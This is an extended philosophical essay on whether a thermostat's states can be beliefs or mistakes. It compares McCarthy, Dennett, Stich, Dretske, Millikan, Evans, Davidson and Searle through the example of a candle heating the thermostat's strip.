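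IAPCT's *The difference between causes and mechanisms of behavior*, which treats the thermostat as a model of control in general, seems to favour the strip reading. If someone sets the house on fire, the thermostat will probably turn the furnace off. It can "know" only what it senses, which is that the air is too warm, not that the house is on fire. However, the air is no more part of the thermostat than the room is. If the thermostat's state can be about the air a centimetre away, we need a reason why it can't be about the air across the room.

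### Why correlation can't choose

Perhaps a state is about whatever it reliably occurs with. Suppose that over several winters the strip springs off the contact 1,000 times. On 990 of those times the room has reached 21°C, and on the other ten a lamp or candle is nearby. The table lists three things the state could be about.

| Candidate | Times it held, out of 1,000 | Is the state false when the candle is there? |
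|---|---|---|
| The room is at 21°C or more | 990 | yes |
| The strip is at 21°C or more | 1,000 | no |
| The room is at 21°C or more, or something hot is near the thermostat | 1,000 | no |

If the thermostat's state is about whatever it matches most often, then it isn't about the room's temperature, because another candidate matches it better, and the thermostat's apparent mistakes about the room were not mistakes. If we require a match in only 95% of cases, all three candidates qualify, and we still can't choose between them. Collecting more data won't help, because every case that would count as a mistake about the room also lowers the rate at which the state matches the room's temperature.

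Theories that explain meaning only by causes face what philosophers call the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a mental symbol that is usually caused by dogs but occasionally by a blow to the head. Such a theory has trouble explaining why the symbol means "dog" instead of "dog or blow to the head". Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality IV* makes a similar point about a compass. Near a strong magnet, the needle points to the magnet's north instead of the Earth's, so it always correctly indicates the strongest field around. Beliefs, however, can be false, as when a cow in a field at dusk makes someone believe that there is a horse in the field.

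McCarthy's criteria for a good belief predicate don't help much either. If we replaced "The room is too hot" with "The strip is too hot" and changed his other two sentences the same way, the new predicate would ascribe the same number of beliefs. They would change at the same moments, and we could use them to predict the same messages to the furnace. McCarthy can point out that beliefs about the room are closer to our idea of what a thermostat would believe, but that may only be because we care about rooms and not about strips. To say that the candle causes a mistake, we need something that makes the room's temperature what the strip is *supposed* to track.

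### Dennett's blanks

In *True Believers*, Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including one about whether the boiler is running and one that starting the boiler is the way to get a warmer room. He then takes most of this back because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most, it can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K.

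What the letters stand for depends on the wiring. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank, where A is the water, F is "high" and K is opening a valve. It could also regulate the speed of a train. Protevi (2016), in notes for a philosophy class, adds the example of a refrigerator.

The refrigerator is a slightly awkward example because a room thermostat closes its contact when the strip is cold. If someone wired it straight to a refrigerator's compressor, the compressor would start when the refrigerator got too cold, make it colder still, and never stop. An electrician would have to move the contact to the other side of the strip. So even the simplest control switch works only if doing K reverses the change in A. But a huge variety of surroundings meet that condition, and Dennett concludes that the thermostat's link to the world is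 too limited to give its states much meaning.

He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It also gets some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. Its new tasks are to choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping.

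Each of these additions rules out jobs that the device could have done before. An eye that detects shivering people is useless in a water tank, though it would still be useful in a bus. The ability to buy boiler fuel is useless in most buses. The internal states also have more roles, since the device can now conclude in several ways that it is cold and use that conclusion as a premise for others.

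Dennett describes this narrowing in terms borrowed from logic. We can treat the device's internal states as a formal system whose words don't yet mean anything, and look for ways of matching the words to things in the world that make the system's statements true. Each successful matching is called a model. The simple thermostat has many models, including the room, the tank and the train. Each added sensor, fact or action is another condition a model must meet, so the number of models falls until in practice (though never in principle) only one is left. Dennett says that the device then has beliefs about heat and about this particular room, partly because we can't imagine anywhere else it would work.

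The constraint works in both directions. A complex device in a given state needs very specific surroundings to operate properly, and if someone moves it, its sensors pick up the difference and its state changes. The simple thermostat can't detect a move from a living room to a train. Dennett thinks we likewise couldn't detect a move to Twin Earth, an imaginary planet that Hilary Putnam described. It differs from Earth only in a way we can't detect, such as the chemistry of what people there call water. So our surroundings also help determine what our beliefs are about. My belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in my cellar and not its twin on Twin Earth, much as the thermostat's state is about the boiler it is wired to.

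### The candle and the improved thermostat

Dennett doesn't try the candle on his improved thermostat, but the result would be interesting. The strip is at 30°C, while the eye finds people huddled in blankets, the ear picks up complaints, and it is December in Winnipeg. A well-designed device would discount the strip and keep the boiler running. The strip reading predicts that the boiler will stop and the room reading predicts that it won't, so for the first time the two readings disagree about what will happen. (Someone could still insist that the device is only tracking a weighted average of its own sensors. This is presumably why Dennett says "never in principle".)

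The improved thermostat also fits Dennett's account of false beliefs, which he thinks need a special history in which they arise from true ones. A man in a bar falsely believes that there is a snake on a barstool because of true beliefs, such as that he seems to see one, that he is in a bar, and that the stool is a yard away. McCarthy's thermostat has only one belief at a time, so when the candle makes that belief false, the thermostat has no true ones from which it could have arisen. This doesn't prove that the thermostat can't be mistaken, but it makes the mistake quite unlike the man's.

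### Is being predictable enough?

Dennett then claims that being a true believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable by the intentional stance. Someone believes that it is raining if the most predictive interpretation of that person includes that belief. He admits that this sounds shallow, but uses the improved thermostat to argue that it isn't, because only a device with complicated insides could be predictable in so many different situations. He finds "no magic moment" in the transition from the thermostat to a system that really has an internal representation of the world. The thermostat therefore belongs among believers, though he calls it about as degenerate a case as anyone could think about for more than a moment.

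The philosopher Stephen Stich thinks this leaves out something essential. His essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011), from the early 1980s, starts with ordinary mistakes. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives us the wrong change, we assume he isn't very good at sums yet, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat us out of two cents. But an ideally rational agent never gets a sum wrong, so we can't describe the boy's mistake if we treat him as one. Dennett answers that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as needed. Stich prefers this to insisting on the ideal, but he thinks we don't need the ideal at all, because we compare the boy with ourselves, and we get sums wrong too.

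This objection hardly affects the thermostat, which has no reasoning to get wrong, but another of Stich's does. Dennett had conceded that it would be upsetting to discover that some "people" were organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich asks why that would be upsetting on Dennett's view. The puppets would be just as predictable as before, so they ought to count as believers, yet Dennett agrees with everyone else that they aren't.

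Suppose the thermostat boxes on the walls of a hotel contain only a sensor, and a clerk in the basement watches the readings and switches each heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C. A guest who ascribes the usual three beliefs to the box (that the room is too cold, too hot or just right) will predict the heater as well as if the box were an ordinary thermostat. But if anything here believes that room 12 is too cold, it is the clerk. Dennett could reply that the guest's predictions will fail when the clerk falls asleep. That isn't much of a difference, though, because predictions about an ordinary thermostat also fail when there is dirt on the contact. Whether the box has beliefs therefore seems to depend partly on what is inside it, and not only on how well ascribing beliefs to it predicts the heater.

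Stich also doubts that we know which beliefs a system "ought" to have. He asks what a frog ought to believe when a fly passes: that an insect is flying off to the right, that there is food over there, or only that something yummy will end up in its mouth if it flicks its tongue. If this kind of fly gives frogs indigestion, ought the frog to believe that too? The thermostat raises the same problem. Its place on the wall and its purpose suggest that it ought to have beliefs about the room, but its only evidence is about the strip.

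Stich himself thinks that when we say someone believes something, we mean they are in a state similar to the one that would make us sincerely say the same thing. The similarity depends partly on what the state leads the person to infer. He doesn't discuss thermostats, but a thermostat infers nothing from the room's being too hot, so its state isn't very similar to ours. But he also thinks that how much similarity we need depends on the conversation, so a parent explaining the candle to a child may need very little.

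### Dretske on who did the wiring

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, tried to explain what makes a state *supposed* to track something. He starts from natural signs. In Feser's (2010) summary of Dretske's paper "Misrepresentation", a natural sign is a more or less reliable indicator of something that typically causes it in a lawlike way. Spots on the face are a natural sign of measles, and expanding metal is a natural sign of rising temperature.

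Dretske calls this relation indication. On his definition, as Ludwig (1993) gives it in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, a state indicates that the room is hot only if, given the state and certain fixed background conditions, the probability that the room is hot is one. Indication can therefore never be false, because if the room is cold, the strip isn't indicating that it is hot.

Dretske uses functions to explain error. A state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it can fail to perform that function. The function also narrows the content. McIntyre, in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, points out that weeks of readings below 0°C may indicate that sweater sales will rise, but a thermometer doesn't represent sweater sales, because nobody designed it to indicate them. By the same reasoning, the strip represents the room's temperature, because the designer put it there to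 indicate that. When the candle heats the strip, the strip misrepresents the room. This supports McCarthy's room reading.

Dretske thinks a representation is a belief only if it also helps to explain what its owner does, and he distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) illustrates the distinction with a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Ludwig applies the distinction to his own thermostat. The temperature falling below 68°F triggers the thermostat, but it turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because someone wired it that way.

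On Dretske's account, an internal state is a belief if it came to control behaviour *because of what it indicated*. His main examples come from conditioning. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, describes a rat in a box where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain already indicated the light, but at first it did not affect bar pressing. After training, it makes the rat press. The connection formed because the state occurred when the light was on, which was when pressing produced food.

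The strip also got its place in the circuit because of what it indicates, but only through the designer's belief about it. If she had wrongly thought that a strip of plain brass curls in the cold, she would have put one in the same place, and it would have indicated nothing useful. Her belief about the strip, together with her wish to sell thermostats, directly explains the wiring. The rat's learning didn't depend on anyone else's belief in this way. The rat wouldn't have learned to press when it saw the light if the light had come on at random. The content of the thermostat's state does explain something, but as part of the designer's reasons and not the thermostat's.

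The thermostat fits Dretske's account of belief well, except that its response isn't learned. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* reports that he used it to show how beliefs and desires work together. An indicator registers the room's temperature, but it turns on the furnace only if the room is below the desired temperature. Dretske didn't count a moth's inborn dive away from a bat as the result of a belief, for the same reason. The moth inherited the connection between the sound and the dive, and would dive whatever the sound had meant in its own lifetime.

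### Trouble with learning and function

Ludwig finds it implausible that explaining what people do requires talking about how they learned to do it. Suppose we became convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes. We would still say that he opened the window because he wanted some fresh air. On Dretske's account, this explanation can't be right, because the man has no learning history.

Ludwig also argues that the rat's brain state acquires its content too late for the content to explain, as Dretske claims, why the state causes the pressing. While the rat is being trained, the state merely indicates the light. It acquires the function of indicating the light only by coming to cause the pressing. Since the state was already causing the pressing, the explanation must be the earlier indication and not the function. Someone might reply that mentioning the content at least directs us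 to the earlier indication, but Ludwig wonders why we don't just mention the indication.

He also objects that one belief can lead to almost any behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back or start plotting your downfall, depending on my other beliefs and desires. Dretske's theory, however, ties a belief to the particular movement it came to cause. This is no problem for a thermostat, because its goal is always the same and its "too cold" state always sends the same message. The theory therefore suits thermostats better than it suits people, even though thermostats have no beliefs on this theory.

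Stich doubts that functions are specific enough to determine a state's content. The trained rat's brain state indicates that the light is on, but also that the experimenter has closed a switch, that pressing the bar will produce a piece of Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Stich has no idea which of these the state has the function of indicating. The thermostat is an easier case because we can ask the designer what its state is supposed to indicate, but that helps only if we accept that the state's content depends on her.

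Stich also discusses birds that learn to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies. Viceroys look like monarchs but don't store the same noxious substance. A bird's inner state indicates a monarch where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch or viceroy" where both are common. If viceroys get gradually rarer across a region, there is no principled place to draw the line between these two cases, and so no answer to whether a bird in the middle that avoids a viceroy has made a mistake. The same problem would arise in a block of flats if more and more tenants put lamps under their thermostats. If content depends on indication alone, the thermostat's state would stop being about the room at some point, but there would be no principled way to say when.

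### Millikan on what the signal is for

Ruth Millikan also explains content by function, but she bases functions on history and doesn't require learning. Roughly, a thing's function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why more of them were produced. A malformed heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping. Manufacturers kept copying thermostats because earlier ones kept rooms at the right temperature, so a new thermostat has that function even if it is broken when new. A designer's intentions can also give a device a function, so the first model of a new kind can have one too.

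Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, stresses that something completely new can have a biological function in this historical sense. A chameleon on an unfamiliar leaf may turn a shade that no chameleon has ever been, and the shade still has the function of hiding it. Similarly, a thermostat's strip may curl by an amount that no strip has before, and the curl still has a function.

Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from the consumer that uses it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* explains the idea with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into trees, while the eagle call makes them look up and the snake call makes them look down. On this account, the hearers' responses determine what each call represents. A call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive, so the call that sends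 them up a tree is true if there is a leopard.

In a heating system, the strip is the producer and the furnace is the consumer. When the strip switches the furnace off, stopping serves the furnace's purpose only if the room is warm enough. The strip's own temperature matters only as a guide to the room's. So the candle produces a false signal, and this supports the room reading without relying on how often the strip and the room agree. Millikan's example of an unreliable signal is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail at the first hint of danger. Many of the slaps are false alarms, but they still mean danger. Likewise, the state of a thermostat surrounded by lamps could be wrong most of the time and still be about the room.

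Millikan also thinks that a simple signal represents both how things are and what to do about it. The strip's signal would then mean something like "the room is too cold, so heat it". That would explain why it was so hard to choose between McCarthy's predicate and the rival interpretation, that the thermostat believes the room needs heat. The choice may only arise for creatures that can separate facts from instructions.

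Her account doesn't remove every ambiguity. Heating an empty house serves no purpose, so perhaps the signal means that the room is cold *and somebody is at home*. This raises Stich's question about the frog again. On her account, a thermostat assembled by chance in a scrapyard would also have no function, so it couldn't be mistaken about anything, even if it worked perfectly and was identical to one from a factory. Some people find that absurd, but it is less so when compared with a forged banknote, which can match a real one exactly and still not be money because of where it came from.

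Even so, Millikan doesn't treat every representation as a belief. In "Biosemantics" (1989) she lists ways human beliefs differ from simpler signals such as bee dances. People can store beliefs for later use, combine them in inferences and deny them. A thermostat does none of this, so its state can be false without being a belief.

### Concepts, and the concept of a mistake

Gareth Evans set a stricter standard, the Generality Constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). A thinker must be able to reuse each part of a thought in other thoughts. For example, a woman who can think that the kitchen is cold, and who has the idea of something being damp, must also be able to think that the kitchen is damp. McCarthy's thermostat fails this test because it has nothing to recombine.

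Evans wanted the same ability to be at work whenever someone thinks of something as damp. A device slightly better than a thermostat might register that the kitchen is cold, that the kitchen is damp, that the bedroom is cold and that the bedroom is damp. If it uses a separate sensor and light for each, it only looks as though it is recombining ideas. We could test for a shared ability by breaking a part. If one fault stops the device from registering damp in both rooms, it was at least using the same component for both. That still wouldn't satisfy Evans, who also connected belief with making judgements and having reasons for them.

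The usual complaint is that this excludes many animals. A vervet's leopard call has no separate part that the monkey could reuse to say that the leopard is asleep, and it isn't clear how freely monkeys can recombine their thoughts. Evans could accept this. He allowed that animals share with us a more primitive kind of state that has content, in that it carries information about the world, but he kept the word "belief" for something more sophisticated. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement with McCarthy partly about the word "belief".

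Donald Davidson went further in "Thought and Talk" (1975), where he argued that nobody can have a belief without having the *concept* of belief, because a believer has to understand the possibility of being mistaken. He later supported this with the example of surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket and am surprised to find the pocket empty. To be surprised, I have to realize that my earlier belief was false, as well as form a new belief about the pocket. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have the idea of a false belief.

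Dennett's improved thermostat would fail this test too. When the candle heats its strip, the thermostat discounts the strip and keeps the boiler on, but it could do that without any idea that it had been wrong. In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson considers an observer who thinks a heat-seeking missile wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may be justified if he has no better explanation, but he is mistaken. The missile moves as it does because people with that desire built it. Dretske's account implies something similar about the thermostat, but Davidson has a different reason for denying that the missile has beliefs. He thinks beliefs require a rich pattern of behaviour, which the missile isn't capable of.

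Davidson accepted that his argument also excludes dogs. He discusses Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and goes up a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. The dog clearly seems to think the cat is in the oak. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Davidson thought we can't make sense of such questions without supposing that the dog has many general beliefs about trees, and that its behaviour doesn't support attributing those beliefs to it.

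Many people will take this as a reason to reject Davidson's standard, which also has awkward results for humans. Children under about four usually fail tests that ask where somebody with a false belief will look for a toy, but few parents doubt that a three-year-old has beliefs. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that being mistaken requires understanding that one could be. The dog is barking up the wrong tree whether or not it has the idea of a wrong tree. If that is enough for a mistake, we can't exclude the thermostat just because it has no concept of error. We would need to point to something else the dog has and the thermostat lacks, such as many beliefs, several senses and a lifetime of learning.

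The accounts therefore differ on two separate matters, whether the candle makes the thermostat's state false and whether that state is a belief:

| Account | Does the candle make the state false? | Is the state a belief? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | yes | yes | a good belief predicate assigns it "The room is too hot" |
| Dennett | only if we let its place and purpose fill in the blanks | barely | the intentional stance works, but the same state would suit a tank or a train |
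| Stich | depends on the conversation | hardly | it leads to no inferences, so it isn't much like our own belief |
| Dretske | yes | no | a designer did the wiring, so the content belongs to the designer's reasons |
| Millikan | yes | no | the signal has a function, but the thermostat can't store it, deny it or reason with it |
| Evans | not as a thought | no | it has no parts that could appear in other thoughts |
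| Davidson | no | no | the thermostat has no idea that it could be mistaken |

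## Whose intentionality is it? Searle's objection and the replies

Dretske traced the content of a thermostat's state back to the reasons of the person who wired it. Searle had reached a similar conclusion in 1980 with a shorter argument. He thinks that when people attribute a belief to a thermostat, the only real intentionality involved is their own.

### The hunk of metal on the wall

In his article, Searle mainly attacks what he calls strong AI, the idea that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. He imagines sitting in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers look just like a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so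 it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle brings up the thermostat when he answers the suggestion that the man, the rulebook and the scrap paper together understand Chinese. By that standard, he says, his stomach would understand things too, because someone could describe it as processing information. He wants a science of the mind to distinguish minds from stomachs by a difference in the things themselves. If the difference depended on the observer, anybody could treat hurricanes as having minds and people as having none. He quotes McCarthy's claim about thermostats as an example of AI researchers blurring the distinction.

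Searle then asks his readers to think for a minute about what it would take to establish that the "hunk of metal on the wall" has real beliefs. Real beliefs have content and conditions of satisfaction, which are the way the world must be for them to be true. They also have a direction of fit, because a belief is supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to be made to match a desire. Beliefs can also be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and Searle thinks the thermostat isn't even a candidate for having states like these.

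The thermostat meets some items on this list more easily than others. It will never be superstitious, but on Millikan's account the strip's signal does have conditions of satisfaction, because the signal is false when a candle warms the strip in a cold room. The signal also has both directions of fit at once, since it represents the room as cold and directs the furnace to turn on. McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time, so he can ascribe a belief to the thermostat without claiming that the belief is ever nervous. Searle would need to explain why a belief must be capable of being nervous, and he doesn't try to do so in the article.

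Searle says openly that he isn't setting out to argue against McCarthy. He simply asserts that the study of the mind starts from certain facts, such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, and that any theory denying these facts is false. He does argue that McCarthy's claim, if true, would be fatal to strong AI as a science, because if thermostats have beliefs then "the mind is everywhere", and strong AI has no hope of telling us what is special about minds.

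Searle's argument is weaker than it looks. McCarthy replied that he did not attribute beliefs to every machine. A theory can also attribute beliefs to thermostats and still explain what sets people apart, just as chemists can classify both water and proteins as molecules and still explain how they differ. People, for instance, draw inferences and have beliefs about their own beliefs.

McCarthy's own wording complicates his protest, though. He wrote that we may usefully ascribe belief only to systems about which "someone's knowledge can best be expressed" that way. He may have meant only that the usefulness of ascribing a belief varies from person to person, but a critic could easily conclude that the belief itself varies in this way.

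### Hunger and "Es regnet"

Searle drew that conclusion in his reply to the article's commentators. If he says that he is hungry, or that Jimmy Carter believes he can win the election, he is stating a psychological fact about himself or Carter, and the intentionality is intrinsic. If he says that the German sentence "Es regnet" means it's raining, he is saying what German speakers mean when they use it, not crediting the sentence with a mental state. Searle calls this an observer-relative ascription, because it credits a thing with intentionality but reports how its users treat it.

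According to Searle, McCarthy takes the thermostat's belief to be like Carter's when it is like the meaning of "Es regnet". People talk about thermostats this way because they designed them for their own purposes, to do a job that a person would otherwise do by using her own beliefs and desires, and not because they suppose that thermostats have a mental life. Somebody who once noticed the chill and put more coal on the fire now has a device that does it for her, and she describes the device as she would have described herself. Searle had said much the same in the article about the automatic door that "knows" when to open. He wrote that our tools are extensions of our purposes, so these metaphors come naturally to us and prove nothing.

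This plausibly explains how people came to talk this way, but it's less clear that it explains what they are saying. If there had never been German speakers, "Es regnet" would mean nothing. But when the landlord says that the thermostat in flat 12 thinks it's 23°C, he is reporting a fact about that thermostat, one that may surprise everyone whose purposes it serves. If all the tenants went away for the winter, the contact would still close at 19°C. Searle can reply that he never denied any physical fact about the contact. In his view, only the further claim that its closing is *about* the room depends on us.

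Searle holds that functions also depend on observers. A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone is looking, but on his view pumping is its function only because observers assign it that function, since no function is intrinsic. If he's right, Millikan can use the function of the strip's signal to show only that the candle causes a mistake by our standards.

Searle's diagnosis also leaves out some of what people say, such as that a wild sunflower wants the light, though nobody designed it for any purpose. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he wrote of "as if" intentionality. The philosopher Paul Churchland, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1994, names sunflowers, thermostats and computers as systems whose states have only this kind. The term covers the sunflower only because the plant behaves a little like something with desires, not because of anyone's plans for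 it.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, one of the 1980 commentators, thought Searle should have asked how much freedom a theorist has in interpreting a system's states, not whose interpretation it is. Even if the theorist supplies the interpretation, it may still belong to the system, depending on her reasons for it. If a computer only shuffles symbols, we can read its states as numbers one day and as letters the next. But if we connect it to sensors and let it draw inferences, it is far from obvious that we would still have a choice. A thermostat has a sensor but draws no inferences, and several sets of beliefs fit it about equally well, so by this test the case for saying that it has beliefs of its own is weak.

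McCarthy (1986) used a similar argument in some notes against Searle. He denied that people can interpret the symbols in the Chinese room however they like. Suppose someone lists the Chinese characters in their standard order and pairs them with English words in alphabetical order. The resulting conversation will follow no rules that anyone could state briefly. If the meaning were entirely up to the observer, this reading should be as good as the usual one. The argument has some force for a long conversation in Chinese, but much less for a thermostat, because its behaviour provides too little information to single out one reading.

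### Marshall's tables

Another commentator, the psychologist John Marshall, compared Searle's certainty that thermostats have no beliefs with people's old certainty that tables are solid. Science later overturned the belief about tables, and it might overturn Searle's too.

Searle answered that the cases differ because scientists discovered previously unknown facts about the microstructure of tables, whereas the relevant facts about thermostats are already well known. He accepted that his claim is empirical and could turn out to be false, just as he could turn out to speak Mandarin without realizing it. But to show that thermostats have beliefs in the sense that he does, we would have to discover something like a nervous system inside them.

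This reply works well against anyone who expects us to discover something new inside the thermostat, but less well against someone who expects us to discover something new about belief. People had watched iron rust for thousands of years, but no one could explain why rusting is like slow burning until chemists worked out that burning is a way of combining with oxygen. Similarly, a discovery about what belief consists of in people could change how we classify thermostats, even if we learned nothing new about the metal strip. Searle would probably say, as he did about Minsky's future science, that such a discovery would give us a new concept and leave the present one unchanged.

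Marshall also questioned the facts that Searle starts from. He quoted Marin Mersenne, a friend of Descartes, who wrote in 1636 that animals have no knowledge of the sounds they hear, and that objects acting on their senses move them as necessarily as a weight moves the wheels of a clock. Searle says something similar about computers, but he takes it for granted that dogs have mental states, and Mersenne was just as confident that they don't. So either Searle's starting facts are less plain than he thinks, or we need some way of telling which confident people to believe.

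The philosopher Roland Puccetti, who mostly agreed with Searle, objected instead that Searle insists on the literal meaning of "belief" when he discusses thermostats but also says that people are machines. Puccetti pointed out that there were literally no machines 10,000 years ago, and our species is at least 100,000 years old.

### McCarthy's weak beliefs

McCarthy disagrees with Searle about where mental concepts come from. In the 1986 notes he says that children ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to people and animals because this explains their behavior. Children learn to connect what they observe in themselves with what others do and say, and they don't need to know anything about neurons. The structure they find isn't completely independent of the body's chemistry, since cocaine affects it. McCarthy thinks Searle objects to the next step, which is to study intelligence in the abstract,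 without such chemical effects. McCarthy calls this step a bet, but he thought it was already succeeding in both AI and psychology.

By December 1987, McCarthy was speaking only of weak mental qualities. He said that organisms as well as machines could have them, and that something could have "a few weak beliefs and goals and not much else".

A quality is "weak" in McCarthy's sense if it correlates with behaviour in some of the ways that a person's mental states do. This definition doesn't depend on observers or their purposes, so "weak" doesn't mean "observer-relative", and McCarthy isn't conceding Searle's point. The curl of the strip correlates with what the heater does whether or not anyone thinks about it, so a weak belief is an objective feature of the thermostat, though it isn't the intrinsic intentionality that Searle has in mind. Searle could answer that it is just a physical property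 with a psychological name. McCarthy chose the name because the property resembles human belief, but Searle might find the resemblance too slight to justify it.

One of McCarthy's examples may explain why he found it hard to separate weak mental qualities from genuine ones. He suspects that people acquire the full set of human mental qualities gradually, as individuals grow up and as cultures develop. A baby learns to say no at about the age of two. Before that, it doesn't always do what people suggest, but the suggestion may be only one of several courses of action competing in its mind. To refuse, the child has to think of the suggestion as an object it can accept or reject. If people acquire genuine mental qualities one at a time like this, there may be no moment when a weak one becomes genuine. Searle doesn't have this difficulty, because he can say that the baby's brain was producing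 intrinsic states all along.

McCarthy (1990), in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium*, rejects the Chinese room argument, arguing that Searle confuses the mental qualities of one process, himself, with those of another process that he is carrying out. But this reply wouldn't help defend the claim that a thermostat has beliefs, because a thermostat isn't carrying out anyone else's program.

### A coin slot in Panama

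In December 1986 McCarthy wrote to thank Dennett for his essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", which appeared the next year, and said Dennett seemed to have really "fathomed" their disagreement with Searle. Dennett uses the term derived intentionality for the aboutness that a thing gets from the people who make or use it. He attacks the doctrine that artifacts have only this kind, while people have an original kind that doesn't come from anything else.

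Nanay (2006) explains that the standard way to defend thinking machines is to argue that their intentionality isn't derived. This defence has come to look more promising because some AI systems acquire impressive abilities without relying on built-in routines. It doesn't help a thermostat, which acquires no abilities. Dennett instead argued that human intentionality is derived too, which Nanay calls rather surprising.

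Dennett starts with an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters. When someone puts in a quarter, the machine goes into a state he calls Q, which we might take to mean "this is a genuine US quarter". The machine can make mistakes, because some worthless metal discs also put it into Q. Then someone ships it to Panama. American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 on the same blanks as US quarters, so the machine can't tell the two coins apart. Either coin puts it into the same physical state as before, but in Panama it is right when it accepts a quarter-balboa and wrong when it accepts a US quarter.

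Dennett says that when the state's meaning changed depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, then it correctly identifies the first one it accepts. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though its states will begin to mean something as soon as someone puts it to use. He imagines that the machine has a counter reading 1,435,792 quarters when it leaves the United States, and asks whether this record would make a difference. He doesn't think there is any hidden fact about the machine.

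The same is true of a thermostat that somebody uses in a water tank or a train. Searle would agree, since he thinks artifacts in general work this way.

Dennett then applies the same rules to people. A man called Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Suppose we take him to a planet with no horses, only "schmorses", which nobody but a trained biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, is he mistakenly thinking it is a horse, or correctly thinking it is a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality say there is a fact about this, even if we can't find it out. Dennett says there needn't be one, just as there isn't for the drinks machine.

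To persuade people who find this hard to accept, Dennett tells another story. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401 and builds a giant robot to carry and protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make deals with other robots, and over the centuries it may take up projects that its owner would have hated. If artifacts have only derived intentionality, so does this robot, however well it plans. But Richard Dawkins described living things, including us, as survival machines that natural selection has built to preserve their genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived from its owner's purposes, ours is derived from the "purposes" of our genes.

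### What Searle can answer

Searle can begin by asking what our intentionality is supposed to derive from. "Es regnet" gets its meaning from German speakers, who mean things, but genes don't mean anything. Dennett admits that deriving our intentionality from genes looks embarrassing, because it makes the literal depend on the metaphorical. He replies that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but still responds to reasons. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm. Searle would say that pumping blood is a cause of the heart's survival, and that only an observer turns it into a reason.

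He can also distinguish a property's origin from what it depends on now. A loaf gets its heat from the oven, but the heat is the loaf's own and lasts for a while after the oven is off. A sentence, however, keeps its meaning only as long as it has users. Natural selection may well explain how we came to have beliefs, but that would make them derived only in the way the loaf's heat is. Dennett needs them to be derived in the way the sentence's meaning is, and the robot story doesn't show this. It does raise the possibility that the robot's states were originally derived from its owner's purposes and later became its own.

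Searle can answer the story about Jones with an example from his 1980 reply. When he looks at a tree, the light sets off a series of neural firings that cause a visual experience. If his brain had been in the same condition with no tree there, he would have had exactly the same experience, but it would have been a hallucination. So whether he really sees a tree depends on the outside world, but his brain is enough to determine what the experience is an experience of. On this view, taking Jones to another planet could make his thought false but couldn't change what he is thinking, whereas taking the drinks machine to Panama does change what its state means.

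If Searle is right about the brain, that is a real difference between people and drinks machines. But he admits that he doesn't know how the brain produces intentionality, and says that apparently nobody else does either. Dennett does have an account of how meanings arise, but he has to accept that there may be no fact about what Jones is thinking.

Even if Dennett is right, his argument gives little support to the claim that a thermostat has beliefs. It would only remove one objection, that somebody built the thermostat for a purpose, because something similar would be true of us. Derived intentionality isn't enough for belief, since encyclopedias have it and nobody thinks they have beliefs. McCarthy's letter adds that things which arose neither by design nor by natural selection almost never have an interesting interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals, which rules out most other objects.

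### Could the thermostat's state be conscious?

Searle had a further reason for rejecting the thermostat, which became more important in his later work. Grover Maxwell, one of the 1980 commentators, quotes him as believing in 1979 that only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional ones, although Searle didn't know how to demonstrate it. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), Searle gave an argument for what he now called the Connection Principle, which holds that every state with intrinsic intentionality must be able, at least in principle, to become conscious.

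Searle's argument depends on what he calls aspectual shape: we always think about a thing under some aspects and not others. A tenant may want to meet her landlord without wanting to meet the man who blocked the stairs this morning, even though they are the same man. We can describe the strip at 18.8°C as responding to the room's being below 19°C, to the room's being too cold for the family, or to the slower movement of the molecules in the air. Nothing about the metal makes one of these descriptions the right one, and Searle thinks the same is true of neurons, considered only as neurons. In his view, the tenant's desire has one aspect and not another because of how things seem to her when she is conscious of it.

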